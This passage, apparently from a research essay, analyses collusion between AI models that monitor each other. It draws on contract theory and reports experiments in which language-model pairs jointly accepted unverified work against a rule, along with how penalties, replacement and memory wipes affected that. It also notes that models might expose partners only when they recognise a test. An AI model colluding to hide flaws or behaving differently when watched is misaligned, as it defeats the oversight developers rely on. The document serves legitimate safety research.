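The Traitor's contract is the best of these remedies against hidden deals because its payments depend only on whether the results were correct, so the client doesn't have to see the secret agreement. A false accusation costs the accuser 25, so the clouds have no reason to invent one.

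Everything depends on the third party being right. If the third party accepts the false result, the traitor forfeits the 25 and finishes with −17. Let h be the chance that the third party recognises the false result. Reporting pays only if

23h − 17(1 − h) > 12,

which means that h must be above 72.5%. The Python programmers whom Kaufman, Murali and colleagues tested rejected only 49% of incorrect assertions. With judges like that and these payments, the follower would keep quiet. A supervisor can pay traitors more, but as with penalties for lying, no amount helps against a falsehood that fools the judge every time.

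Dong and colleagues also assume that no money comes from outside. If it does, they suggest raising the deposits, which requires a rough estimate of the outside stakes. They analyse only one job at a time. If the jobs repeat, the threshold for sustaining collusion with the payments in the table is (21 − 10) / (21 − 6), or 0.73. Two clouds that expect to share about four jobs can therefore sustain collusion against the Prisoner's contract without a side contract. If the deposit is raised from 40 to 400, they must expect to share about 94 jobs.

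### Contracts that expect side deals

Another line of research assumes that the parties will make side deals and enforce them. In a 1986 model by the economist Jean Tirole, an employer hires a supervisor to collect evidence about a worker, and the worker can bribe the supervisor to hide it. The employer can prevent this by paying the supervisor more for the evidence than the worker would pay to suppress it.

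In AI oversight, a monitor model might review a coding model's work. If releasing a flawed program is worth 5 to the coding model, the monitor's reward for revealing the flaw must be more than 5. If the monitor also values the release at 5, the reward must be more than 10, which is the 2kv from the zero-sum example. This works even when the developer can't observe side deals, because it makes every deal unprofitable. But the developer has to know how much the models value the release. The monitor may be able to hide evidence, but it must not be able to invent it, or a large reward will produce false alarms.

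Glover quotes Tirole's later view that if repeated dealings enforce side contracts, economists should study those dealings directly. This is good advice for studying AI models, because a developer can decide how long two models work together but may never find out what they have agreed.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort added in 1997 that colluders often hide information from each other too. A firm trying to fix prices doesn't know its rival's true costs, so the two may fail to agree on how to share the gains. This difficulty protects employers and regulators, but AI models may face much less of it. Two copies of a model have the same abilities and inclinations, so these aren't hidden between them, and one model can sometimes read everything the other has read. Keeping each model's evidence private therefore makes collusion harder and their errors less similar.

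*Implementing action profiles when agents collude* concludes that when agents can deviate together, collusion-proof pay must consist of a fixed wage plus a collective bonus. Agents who share a bonus gain nothing by cheating their employer, but they are no longer opponents, which is a problem for a scheme that relies on opposed models. The bonus must also depend on a result the employer can observe, such as whether a released program fails, and some claims never produce such a result.

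### Measures for AI systems

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the measures used against human collusion into sanctions, leniency for informers, monitoring, market design and governance, and suggests an AI version of each. Leniency has a strong record. When European truck makers fixed prices, MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the others paid €2.93 billion between them. In simulations, Chica and others penalised pricing programs whose prices were above the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty increased.

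That penalty worked because a high price is visible, whereas agreement on a false report looks the same as agreement on a true one. Idowu and colleagues use the term "boundary problem" for the general difficulty of telling useful cooperation from collusion. They note that a developer can copy or slightly modify a model at almost no cost, so the model's bad reputation may not follow the new version. This matters less to a developer who trains both models than to a company that hires other firms' agents.

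*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies deposits and rewards for informers to AI agents that control robots. An agent that reports collusion must put up a deposit, which it loses if the report is false, and cryptography hides its identity so that the others can't retaliate. In simulated and physical tests, the agents performed about as well as agents that weren't colluding. Liu and colleagues assume that the manager is honest and that agents collude only when it benefits them.

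Anonymity doesn't work with only two agents, because the one that didn't inform knows that the other did. Random spot checks would help, since an exposed agent couldn't be sure whether its partner had informed on it or a check had caught it.

Cahyono tested what happens after collusion has begun. Two language models each checked a piece of code and then decided whether to accept the other's work. A rule allowed them to accept only after reading the other's complete log, but the logs were too long to send. The models could follow the rule only by rejecting everything, while the reward usually favoured accepting. Shi and others, who designed this game, had found that models came to ignore the rule together in 94% of runs. Cahyono let 45 pairs reach that point and then changed one thing at a time. The table shows how often both models went on accepting unverified work:

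| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the models are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One model's memory wiped, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

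Penalties had much less effect than incentive theory predicts. But these models weren't being trained on the reward and could respond only to what they read. The same penalties might work better in training, where they would change the models' weights.

Replacing one model also failed to reliably prevent collusion. Companies rotate auditors to avoid it, and simple pricing programs do stop colluding when they meet a new rival. In Cahyono's experiment, the newcomer always began by rejecting unverified work. But while the reward continued, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model. Using a different model delayed collusion in some pairs but did not prevent it.

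Wiping both models' memories worked every time once the reward had stopped, which supports Drexler's preference for single decisions without a history. A supervisor who asks separate questions can easily wipe the memories between them. This is much harder with agents that work on one project for days and need to remember what they have done.

The experiment is weaker evidence about whether models will lie together. The models were ignoring a rule that any acceptance would break, and most of the work they accepted was probably sound. When Cahyono made it possible to send complete logs and planted faulty work, the colluding models accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces.

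### Evidence that would move each side

Researchers could test both views with the game in which two models find a flaw. They would give both models a known benefit k from releasing the program and vary the prize for exposing a partner. In a single round without memory, a self-interested model should expose its partner for any prize above k. They could measure the smallest prize that leads each generation of models to expose a partner.

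If that prize stayed close to k as models became more capable, even for pairs of copies, Yudkowsky's claim would look less likely, but this wouldn't refute it, because the claim is about systems far beyond today's. If the prize rose steadily, Hotz would be wrong about single rounds, and a supervisor couldn't rely on short relationships to prevent collusion.

Larger groups would provide the clearest test of Drexler's view. The researchers could repeat the test with five and then twenty models from different developers, giving them no memory and only narrow channels of communication. If twenty such models hid flaws together as often as two did, that would be strong evidence against his view. If collusion became more common in pairs as models improved but stayed rare in the large groups, davidad's distinction would be right. Cahyono cites a study by Keppo and others in which adding sellers to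 a simulated market reduced collusion between language models, though not at every step. Models of different sizes still colluded in that study, which suggests that a difference in size alone isn't the kind of diversity Drexler needs.

In a test for collusion, the models would have to believe that the stakes were real, because a capable model that recognised the test might expose its partner only during tests. The researchers would also need to plant the flaws themselves, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether a pair had hidden a flaw or never found one.
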